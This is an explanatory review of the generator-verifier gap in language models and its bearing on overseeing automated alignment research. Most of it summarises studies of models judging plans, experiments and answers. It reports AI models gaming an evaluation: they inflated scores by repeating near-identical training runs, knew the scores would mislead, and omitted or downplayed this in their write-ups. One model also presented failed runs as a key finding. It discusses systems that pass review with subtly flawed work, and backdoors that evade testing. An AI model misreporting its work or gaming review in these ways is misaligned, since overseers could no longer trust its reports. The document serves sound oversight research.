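Language models judged plans poorly in the first studies. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a language model proposed plans for stacking blocks and a language-model verifier judged them, until the verifier approved one or 15 rounds had passed. The verifier accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. The second figure is high partly because the loop stopped as soon as the verifier approved a plan, so the final plans included many of the verifier's mistakes. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much lower false positive rate on the same kind of task, 64 out of 345. But when the blocks and actions had unfamiliar names, the model rejected 100 of 103 valid plans.

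In the 2024 experiments, criticism from the model itself raised the share of block-stacking problems solved from 40% to 55%, while feedback from an exact external checker raised it to up to 87%. Such a checker can identify the first impossible action and which of its conditions the plan fails to meet, so the model has a specific error to fix. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a general system of this kind, in which models generate plans and external critics check them.

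Later work showed that much depended on how the model checked plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to take each action in turn, compare its conditions with the current situation and write down the new situation. Checking and revising its own plans this way raised the model's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, close to the 91.5% it reached with an exact checker. On problems with up to seven blocks, the final success rate was 79.5% with these instructions and the puzzle's rules in the prompt, and 57.5% without either, barely better than the model's first attempts. Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the model approved.

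*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 judged 99.6% of plans correctly, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o. The published scores imply that GPT-5 accepted only about one invalid plan in 200. Its accuracy fell to 95.9% when it instead translated each plan into a formal description for an exact checker, and that figure excludes the 6.9% of cases with no usable result. An exact checker can therefore be less reliable than the model's own judgement if the model has to write the description the checker uses.

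Models have also become much better at producing plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested them on 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 and GPT-3.5, an early model, solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. An exact checker confirmed every plan, including several of more than 200 steps.

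More checking doesn't always help a model find a plan. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which includes route-finding tasks, reports more checking in failed responses than in successful ones, measured by how often words such as "check" appeared. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the models check possible routes without recording which ones they have already ruled out.

A verifier that is reliable on short plans may also fail on long ones. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones if every effect of an action always changes something. For example, if people can press "on" only when a light is off and "off" only when it is on, a checker can tell whether the light is on by counting the presses. If people can also press "on" when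 the light is already on, counting no longer works, because after "on, on, off" there have been more "on" presses than "off" presses but the light is off. The checker has to identify the last press, and Sarrof and colleagues do not expect transformers to learn to do this reliably for plans much longer than those they were trained on.

### Judging unfinished plans

Fewer experiments have tested whether models can judge what is still possible, which they need to do when searching for a plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this ability with checking a given plan. Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, found the first impossible action in a faulty plan 93.1% of the time. It was right 56.9% of the time when asked to name a fact that could never become true from the current situation, and only 6.9% of the time when asked to name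 an action that could never become possible. Larger models and longer reasoning improved plan checking much more than these judgements.

Much of the difference came from having to name an answer. When the question supplied a candidate and the models only had to say yes or no, they averaged about 71% accuracy on checking plans, 75% on reachable facts and 63% on reachable actions. The reduction needs only yes-or-no answers, but guessing would get about half of these right. In a search that depended on 20 answers, a model with 75% accuracy would get them all right about once in 300 attempts. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

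Models have also been bad at recognising when no plan exists. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4o, some impossible tasks, such as delivering a package in a city with no truck. The models recognised that the task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. Adding a critic that saw the same information as the model barely reduced the number of illegal actions, and its objections caused more attempts to run out of time. These models were not trained for long reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

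### Plans for the real world

All these tests had a written description of what each action does, which most plans that matter to people lack. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* warns that an outline, such as a wedding plan, is easy to mistake for a plan that someone could carry out. A program can simulate loading a package onto a truck and driving it to London, but it can't simulate an instruction to keep the guests happy.

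Uncertainty alone makes plans harder to check. If each of 30 actions has two possible results, a plan has about a billion possible outcomes. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that evaluating such a plan is PP-complete even when all the probabilities are known. Problems in the class PP can require adding up the probabilities of a huge number of cases. The hardest of them are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Finding a good plan is harder still, as far as anyone knows, because it combines a search over plans with this evaluation. In practice, random simulations can estimate a plan's chance of success, but 10,000 simulations have only about a 1% chance of including a disaster whose probability is one in a million.

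In the real world, the judge also has to predict what a plan will do. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a robot whose critic judges plans by the outcomes that a learned model of the world predicts. With one world model, approved plans succeeded 59% of the time, while plans that the robot carried out without approval, because the critic had approved none in time, succeeded 67% of the time. Mistakes in carrying out the plans affected both figures. In a separate ranking test that excluded such mistakes, two world models scored 97.6% and 71.4%, so the critic's usefulness depended heavily on the accuracy of the predictions.

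A planner needs the same predictions, which is a reason to think that a reliable judge of real plans could also produce good ones. Suppose a town wants to halve its flood risk in ten years on a fixed budget, and someone can always tell whether a given measure would leave it enough time and money to succeed. That person could choose the measures one at a time. The deadline and budget would keep the search from looping forever, as the step limit does for the blocks.

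A reviewer of real plans often has to judge unfinished ones. A complete plan would cover every possible result of every measure, and ten measures with three possible results each can play out in 59,049 ways. The town's planners would more likely specify the first few measures and promise a review in year three. To approve that plan, the reviewer has to judge whether good options will remain in year three, whatever has happened by then.

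One good objection to this argument is that prediction is only part of planning. The checker in classical planning predicts every effect perfectly, yet finding a plan can still be very hard. A reviewer who can predict the result of a fully specified flood plan, but has no quick way to judge a partial one, could therefore supervise a planner who is much better at searching. Another objection is that choosing one measure at a time requires a list of possible measures. An engineer might recognise a good design for a flood barrier without being able to invent it, so an AI system that proposed designs would still be useful.

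People also seem to judge unfinished work well in fields where they have no skill. Halfway through an operation, a hospital manager may correctly expect it to succeed because the surgeon has an excellent record. But the manager is judging the surgeon, and couldn't say which of several possible cuts would keep the patient safe. A manager who used these judgements to choose the cuts would soon fail.

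The argument therefore holds for someone who can reliably compare the possible next steps, but not for someone who can only predict the results of complete plans or who trusts a planner's record. People who review only complete plans don't have to compare next steps, but their predictions are least reliable for plans unlike any tried before. An AI system that searches for plans people will approve may well find ones whose harmful effects they don't foresee.

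An overseer can sometimes replace prediction with observation. The town could try a new pump in one street and check the results before buying more. This works when results appear quickly and the town can undo the step, but not for diverting a river. Even a series of good results doesn't show that the next step is safe, particularly if an adversary wrote the plan. For steps whose results would come too late, the overseer could set strict limits, such as a cap on spending and a ban on anything irreversible. This would rule out many good plans, just as a customer who accepts only programs with fixed loops rejects many that would halt. The overseer would still have to predict whether each step is reversible, but that is usually easier than predicting the outcome of the whole plan.

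## Judging research, including alignment research

Plans to automate alignment research depend on people, or AI systems they trust, being able to tell good research from bad. In Leike's plan, AI systems produce most of the research and people evaluate it. The results would then influence how developers build the next generation of AI, so a flaw that people miss could affect every later system. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* acknowledges that this influence gives AI systems a way to try to gain power, so people need to scrutinise the research especially closely.

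### What agreement between reviewers shows

Leike's main evidence that research is easier to judge than to produce comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When the organisers had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Leike considers this very high, given that writing the papers took more than 80 times as much effort as reviewing them.

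The two committees agree partly because both reject most papers. The organisers ran the experiment in 2014 and 2021, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. That fits the 77% agreement rate if each committee accepts 23 of every 100 papers. If each picked 23 at random, they would still agree on about 65% of decisions.

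The reviews do contain information, since an accepted paper has about a 50% chance of being accepted by a second committee, compared with 23% for a random paper. Leike also cites 94% agreement on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or special mention. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how rare that rating is. If 3% of papers receive it and the figure measures how often two committees agree on whether a paper should, committees choosing at random would also agree 94% of the time.

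Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the reviewers were right. If everyone in a field trusts a test that measures the wrong thing, both committees will accept papers that rely on it. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. Leike therefore limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

AI can also make writing a paper faster than reviewing it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Reviewing each for twelve hours would take 1,200 hours, over five times as long as the system took to write them. Acceptance is also weaker evidence of quality when papers are quick to produce, because a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each of 20 poor papers independently had a 5% chance of acceptance, there would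 be a 64% chance that at least one was accepted.

### Work that only looks good

Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, this would also be a problem for research done by humans. Someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

Critics reply that people may be too easy to convince. In philosophy and cryptography, people have often accepted informal arguments with hidden flaws. Putting an argument into mathematical form doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to argue informally that the definitions capture what people care about.

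Leike's defenders answer that recognising a good encryption method is clearly easier than inventing one, but this leaves out the effort of learning to recognise one. Cryptographers first had to discover the kinds of attack that a method must withstand. One critic guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth as much effort as acquiring that knowledge. Even with that knowledge, nobody has yet proved AES secure. Alignment researchers have no comparable list of attacks, so most of the work of learning to evaluate alignment research may still be ahead of them.

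Another reply to Leike is that vastly more alignment proposals look good than are good. Suppose 2^200 texts would look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of these are correct. A system that picked a promising text at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one. If years of expert study cut the number of promising texts to 2^150, the chance would still be 1 in 2^50.

These numbers are invented, and the same argument would imply that human researchers almost never write anything correct. Researchers don't pick at random from everything that could convince a reviewer, because they are usually trying to find out what is true. The share of approved work that is right depends on what the generator tends to produce, not on how many wrong answers could pass. But training a system to win approval doesn't reward correct proposals over wrong ones that also pass, so the argument applies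 better to such a system than to an honest researcher.

Reviewers of human work benefit from the authors' honesty, often without noticing. Human authors make mistakes, but they rarely design a proposal to look safe when it isn't. A review process with a good record on human work could therefore fail on work from a system trained to pass review.

Fooling a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a proposal is probably easier than writing a good proposal. But if well-informed critics have weeks to look for flaws, doing good work may become the easier way to pass. Nobody knows how long a review would have to be for that to happen in alignment research.

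### Can models recognise a flawed experiment?

If AI systems are to help review research, they need to recognise experiments that can't support their conclusions. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tampered ML* with 1,858 pairs of experimental designs. They started from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. Language models turned an experiment from each paper into a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long, and wrote a second version with one planted flaw. The median edit changed 2% of the text.

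In the most common type of flaw, the experiment changed something else along with the method under test, so nobody could tell which change had caused the result. In others, one method was tuned more than the method it was compared with, or a method used information from the test data. Automated checks removed pairs in which the edit made no real difference to the experiment or the wording revealed the flaw.

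Each model had to choose the sounder design, then choose again with the two designs in the opposite order. A pair counted as correct only if the model was right both times, so guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

The order of the two designs strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When models were right in only one order, the original design often came first in that order. In 85.5% of the pairs that models got right in only one order, their reasoning had correctly identified the planted flaw, yet they chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. One model objected to a design that left failures out of a win rate, but praised the same choice when the designs were swapped.

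Models also rewarded features that have little to do with soundness. They treated extra detail as rigour and common practice as proof that a method is valid, and they sometimes repeated the flawed proposal's own justification as evidence for it. One model noticed that a design leaked information but preferred it because the proposal disclosed the leak. A system could easily add all of these features to bad work to win approval.

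On a harder subset of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design had a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. An overseer doesn't know which flaws a real proposal contains, but could ask a model to look for each type in turn, though this might also produce more false alarms.

Real proposals don't come with a corrected copy for comparison, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 was again the best, but it scored the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse this way than when it saw the two designs side by side.

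These figures don't measure how often models miss flaws in ordinary research. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models found easy, which lowers the scores. They also estimate, from a review by people with graduate training, that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, so a perfect judge that had to guess on the rest would score about 93%. On the other hand, real proposals can have several flaws, and an adversary may have tried to hide them.

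When the human reviewers did not count a planted flaw as a flaw, it was mostly because they saw the altered design as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. A proof checker applies fixed rules to decide whether a step is valid, but experts who understand a research design equally well can still disagree about whether it contains a mistake.

### What happens when someone carries out the work

Running an experiment can reveal problems that nobody noticed in the proposal. Kong and colleagues' survey of work up to June 2026 reports that AI-generated ideas often look promising but weaken once someone implements them. A reviewer who sees only the idea may therefore rate it too highly.

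The results can also mislead reviewers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours. After an adjustment for training speed, the better result achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would make the scores misleading. One write-up barely mentioned the repeated runs and the other omitted them. The write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the benefit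 of automating it.

Other tests by Epoch AI found that models had poor judgement about which results matter. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involved judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

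Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers could be useful critics even when the AI agents they advised did weak research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

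This suggests that finding flaws in research can be easier for current models than fixing them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, so the study can't show whether they would have recognised a good paper.

The human grading was thorough but took a lot of expert time. The graders had spent months on the same questions before they began, and Kirgis and colleagues write that grading of this kind takes experts days. Leike's figure of 12 hours doesn't include the years that reviewers spend learning their field, but here even the preparation for one particular question took longer than the agents' work. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach.

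### Research that experiments can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. A claim that a training method makes a model less deceptive is empirical, while an argument about how a future system might deceive its developers is conceptual if nobody can test it yet. Ideas can move between the categories. Relativity, for example, was a conceptual breakthrough, but astronomers could check what it implied about Mercury's orbit.

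AI systems already do well at some empirical alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. People could measure an idea's effects, so they didn't have to judge whether the idea was clever.

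Such work does fairly well on the first of the four questions, because someone can test a finished method without being able to choose the steps towards it. Early judgements about research are difficult. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. An overseer might be no better than the agents at choosing a direction but still be able to measure whether the final method works.

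*Tampered ML* gives reason for concern about the second question, whether the verifier stays reliable on the cases a search would produce. A search for designs that reviewers approve could easily produce ones that are sound except for one small detail. When reviewers are unsure whether a detail matters, they can sometimes settle it by running both versions of the experiment.

Fresh experiments also help with the third question, how errors grow under search. Suppose a training method has no effect, but its score varies randomly from run to run. The best of 20 runs will on average score almost two standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of a larger number will score higher still. If the overseer reruns the method with a new random seed, the expected improvement is zero. Over a longer search, the overseer can hide some tests from the generator and replace them once the generator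 has learned to exploit them.

The fourth question, whether someone could build a wrong answer that passes, is harder to answer. A method could make a model behave properly in every test its developers think of and badly elsewhere. Repeating the same tests wouldn't reveal this, and there are some backdoors that no efficient test can find. Experiments are therefore much better at catching honest mistakes and lucky results than deliberate sabotage.

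### Research that only argument can test

Conceptual research does worse on all four questions. An overseer can check each step of a formal proof without knowing what the later steps will be. But an early step in a conceptual argument may introduce a definition of "deception" or "control", which the overseer should accept only if it will turn out to be useful. Judging that step is close to judging whether the argument can still succeed. An overseer who could do that reliably could also build good arguments by trying many steps and keeping the ones they judge promising. An overseer who can't may also be unable to judge the finished argument.

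Reviewers' reliability is also hard to measure, because few conceptual questions have settled answers. One way to measure it is to plant errors in good philosophical arguments and count how many the reviewers catch, much as *Tampered ML* does with experiments. This only tests whether reviewers catch errors that someone already knows how to make.

If a system keeps searching for arguments that reviewers will approve, the overseer may not notice that a growing share of them are bad. The overseer could recheck a sample of code or experiments with a slower, more reliable method, but for conceptual work the main option is to have people think about it more, and they may share the first reviewers' mistakes. Leike himself writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual work is real progress. AI critics that debate each other may uncover more flaws, but people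 would still have to decide which criticisms are right.

An adversary can also mislead reviewers more easily when no set of rules excludes every wrong argument. An overseer could test the review process by asking a separate team to write convincing arguments for false conclusions, and any argument that passed would show a weakness. But for many important questions, nobody knows which conclusions are false.

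Automating alignment research still requires some conceptual judgement. Before using a powerful new system, developers need an argument that it will be safe in situations they haven't tested, and they can't check that argument by waiting for a disaster. Engineers make similar arguments about rockets and nuclear plants, but they can draw on extensive experimental knowledge. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research could provide such knowledge about AI, including which review methods work and how AI systems behave on tasks that people can't check.

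An overseer can also consider how a system produced its work. A detective is more likely to believe a detailed, consistent alibi if the suspect seems unable to invent one. Similarly, a long record of honest work on questions with known answers would be some reason to trust a system on questions without them. That record would be weak evidence if the system could tell which answers people could check.

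## Measuring the gap in language models

Researchers have tried to measure the generator-verifier gap in language models since at least 2022. Some found that models judge answers much better than they produce them, others found almost no difference, and a few found the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental design.

### A fair comparison

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model is better at checking answers to one kind of problem than at producing them. The same model has to do both jobs on the same problems, because otherwise the result may only show that one model is stronger or that one set of problems is easier. The overseer chooses 100 problems with known answers and has the model answer each one ten times. In separate sessions, the model then judges all 1,000 of its answers without seeing the known correct answers. Say 400 of the model's answers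 are right, a success rate of 40%.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how well a verifier judges answers. A verifier that called all 1,000 answers wrong would be correct 600 times. Its accuracy would be 60%, which is 20 points above the model's success rate at solving, even though it had examined none of the answers. The overseer should therefore report both the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on this measure, the same as tossing a coin.

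Balanced accuracy is still not comparable with a success rate, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones. Someone who knows half of the world's capitals will score 50% when asked to name them. With the same knowledge, they will score about 75% when asked whether a given city is a country's capital, because they will guess right about half the time when they don't know.

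Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a verifier can also be accurate because it recognises hard problems. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 100 problems and never solves the other 60. A verifier that could tell which problems were hard would judge all 1,000 answers correctly without reading them. An overseer could use its verdicts to decide which answers to distrust, but they would not help the model choose a better answer to any problem. To find out whether a verifier can help the model choose, the overseer has to compare its verdicts on right and wrong answers to the same problem.

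Judging also uses computing power that the generator could have used. If judging ten answers takes as much computing power as writing ten more, the fair comparison is with having the model write 20 answers and submit the most common one. Few studies make this comparison. Saunders and colleagues came close when they had a model revise its summaries in response to its own criticism. Choosing the best of several criticisms and then revising did about as well as using roughly the same computing power to write eight summaries and choose the best.

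### Three quantities called the gap

In some papers, the gap is the difference between a model's accuracy at judging answers and its accuracy at producing them. This measure is the most vulnerable to base rates and guessing.

In others, the gap is the gain from filtering. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the success rate among the answers a verifier favours minus the success rate among all answers. Suppose the verifier in the example accepts 360 of the 400 right answers and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. Then 67% of the 540 accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all answers, a gain of 27 points. Accepting every answer would gain nothing, so this measure doesn't reward a verifier for giving the same verdict every time.

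The gain depends on the generator as well as the verifier. With the same error rates, a verifier would raise a generator's accuracy from 90% to 96%, a gain of only 6 points. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In this simplified example, the relative gap rises from 44% to 64% while the plain gain falls, so two papers using different measures could report opposite trends from the same data.

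Saunders and colleagues measured a different gap, between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it will state. This matters for oversight because people can check a stated flaw but must take a bare verdict on trust. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, say whether a summary had flaws and describe a flaw. One flawed summary described a story's medieval kingdom without mentioning that it was in a video game. They then compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's verdicts, and the other used people's judgments of how severe its stated flaws were.

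The verdicts led to better choices than the stated flaws did, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. The verdicts also led to better choices on satisfiability problems, where stating a flaw only means naming a condition that the assignment fails to meet. But the stated flaws led to better choices on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. A verdict can draw on clues that don't identify a flaw, such as writing style. Stated flaws have a different advantage, because a model can suggest a flaw it is unsure about and a person will discard it if it is wrong.

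### Gains from judging one's own answers

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from base models of various sizes, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and had each model judge each of its own answers once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their answers by these judgments. With suitable instructions for judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

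A task that is easy to check in theory may not produce a gap in practice, because a model benefits only if it can do the check correctly. Checking a filled-in Sudoku grid, for example, takes a few comparisons, while solving large grids is NP-hard. Yet on small four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved about 2% or fewer, and filtering did not help them. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and filtering raised this to 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not check grids reliably, perhaps because they had seen little Sudoku checking in training.

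The researchers also trained each model on the answers it had accepted and repeated the process. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The models succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the share of problems they could solve at least once in many attempts fell. They may have been rejecting answers that were unusual but correct.

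In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They had each of 14 models choose the best of several answers it had written, then compared the chosen answer with a random one from the same set. Across four tasks covering mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, the chosen answers were significantly better than the random ones in only two of 56 experiments.

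The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a gain of a few points can count as a gap in one and as no reliable gap in the other. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, choosing raised a model's score on school-level word problems from 44.0% to 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues report that their largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with any one of three ways of judging, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

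*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that models gained least from judging their own answers. Better solvers did not gain more. The apparent conflict with *Mind the Gap* may arise because many newer models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

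If a model checks its work while solving a problem, its solving score already includes the benefit of checking, so a small gain from a further round of judging doesn't show that the model is a poor verifier. The gain from having the model judge another system's answers is more useful to an overseer who wants to use it to check that system's work.

### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

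Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the verifier came from a different model family than the generator. Stronger models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of closely related models, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models. An overseer with two equally capable verifiers should therefore prefer the one less similar to the generator.

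Song and colleagues paired large and small models as generators and verifiers. They found that filtering the generator's answers helped more when the verifier was larger and less when the generator was larger. A smaller verifier did not always improve a larger generator's results. Scalable oversight faces this problem because the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the reason by having 15 models judge their own and one another's answers. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model wrote 64 answers per problem, and the verifiers judged eight of these, half right and half wrong where possible. To compare how well verifiers caught different generators' mistakes, the researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

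In mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If each generator were right half the time and the verifier accepted every right answer, discarding the rejected answers would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 76% for the weak generator, but only to 55% for the strong one. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

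Verifiers accepted more right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, in which case checking is no easier than solving. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections the researchers examined included a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

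This is also why it matters whether a verifier sees a reference answer. A verifier that has one may only have to compare two final lines, so a high score doesn't show that it could have judged the work without one. An overseer of work that only the AI can do will have no reference answer, so the relevant experiments are those that withhold it.

Better solvers were generally better verifiers, as in *Hard2Verify*, but this depended on how hard the problems were. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers' accuracy rose steadily with their ability to solve. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. With strong generators, filtering by GPT-4o gained at most about 10 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well. A stronger verifier therefore adds little on some tasks, though these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 and don't show where current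 verifiers would level off.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

For factual questions, the results depend heavily on where the answers come from. Song and colleagues found almost no gain from filtering on general-knowledge questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering raised that by less than one percentage point. They argued that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so judging the answer adds no information.

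In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a clear gap by controlling what the models learned. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. During training, they repeatedly tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

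All the models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could state them. With very little training they could do neither, and with enough training most could do both, so the gap usually existed only at intermediate amounts of training. The gap reopened when the researchers trained the models further on unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

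After the models were trained on a changed fact, they stated the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. Nothing in the new training sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong. A verifier trained on successive editions of a rulebook might likewise approve work that follows an outdated rule.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models generally did well on heavily reported facts and poorly on obscure ones, and the gap appeared on facts in between. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. A model that could produce half the scores and guessed on the rest would reach 75%, so GPT 5.4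 could verify some scores it could not produce. But the advantage of verifying over producing is much smaller than the 34 points between 50% and 84%.

Much of the difference from Song and colleagues' result probably comes from the source of the wrong answers. In Song and colleagues' study, models judged their own mistakes, to which they had already assigned enough probability to generate them. *The Future of Facts* gave models candidate answers that included the right one even when the model could not have produced it.

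### Applying a standard and writing one out

Besides test suites, Chen and colleagues used a much simpler task in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version, the model said whether each word fitted the rule. In the other, it listed all the words that did. The largest model in the main series, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1 when judging single words and 0.48 when writing the list. With numbers and rules such as "is even", it scored 1.00 for judging and 0.79 for listing.

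The models could easily state the rule. When Chen and colleagues asked smaller models of the same series to write it as a short program and ran the program on the list, the scores were at least 0.98. The format caused part of the difficulty with listing. Giving a 14-billion-parameter model a form with a box to tick for every word raised its score from 0.40 to 0.53, still below its score of 0.76 for judging single words.

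Anyone who can judge the words in this task can also produce the list, by checking each of the 15 words and keeping those that fit. In the main comparison, the models had to write the list without reasoning first, while judging took 15 separate turns. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, its listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, within 0.01 of its judging score. The gap arose because the model had no chance to apply its own judgement before writing the list. Reasoning helped less reliably with test suites, where the model had no short rule to apply word by word.

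An overseer who asks a model for an answer key can therefore often get a better one by having the model write the rule or go through the candidates one at a time. Neither method works when nobody can list the candidates or state the rule, as when the answer key would have to include everything that could make a research plan unsafe.

### Models that write better than they judge

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without understanding it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In ten of the tasks, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people but was worse than they were at picking the right answer from a list. The models did worst when the wrong options resembled the right one. In a summarising task, GPT-4 always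 chose correctly when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people did well in both cases.

These results compare models with people, so they don't show that models judge worse than they write, although they are often read that way. A model could judge better than it writes and still fit the pattern if people's advantage at judging were larger. In the image experiments, for example, models matched images with descriptions less accurately than people did, but more accurately than the image generator followed its instructions. The drop to 19% is more worrying for oversight, because a generator that searches for answers that will be approved will tend to produce subtly wrong ones.

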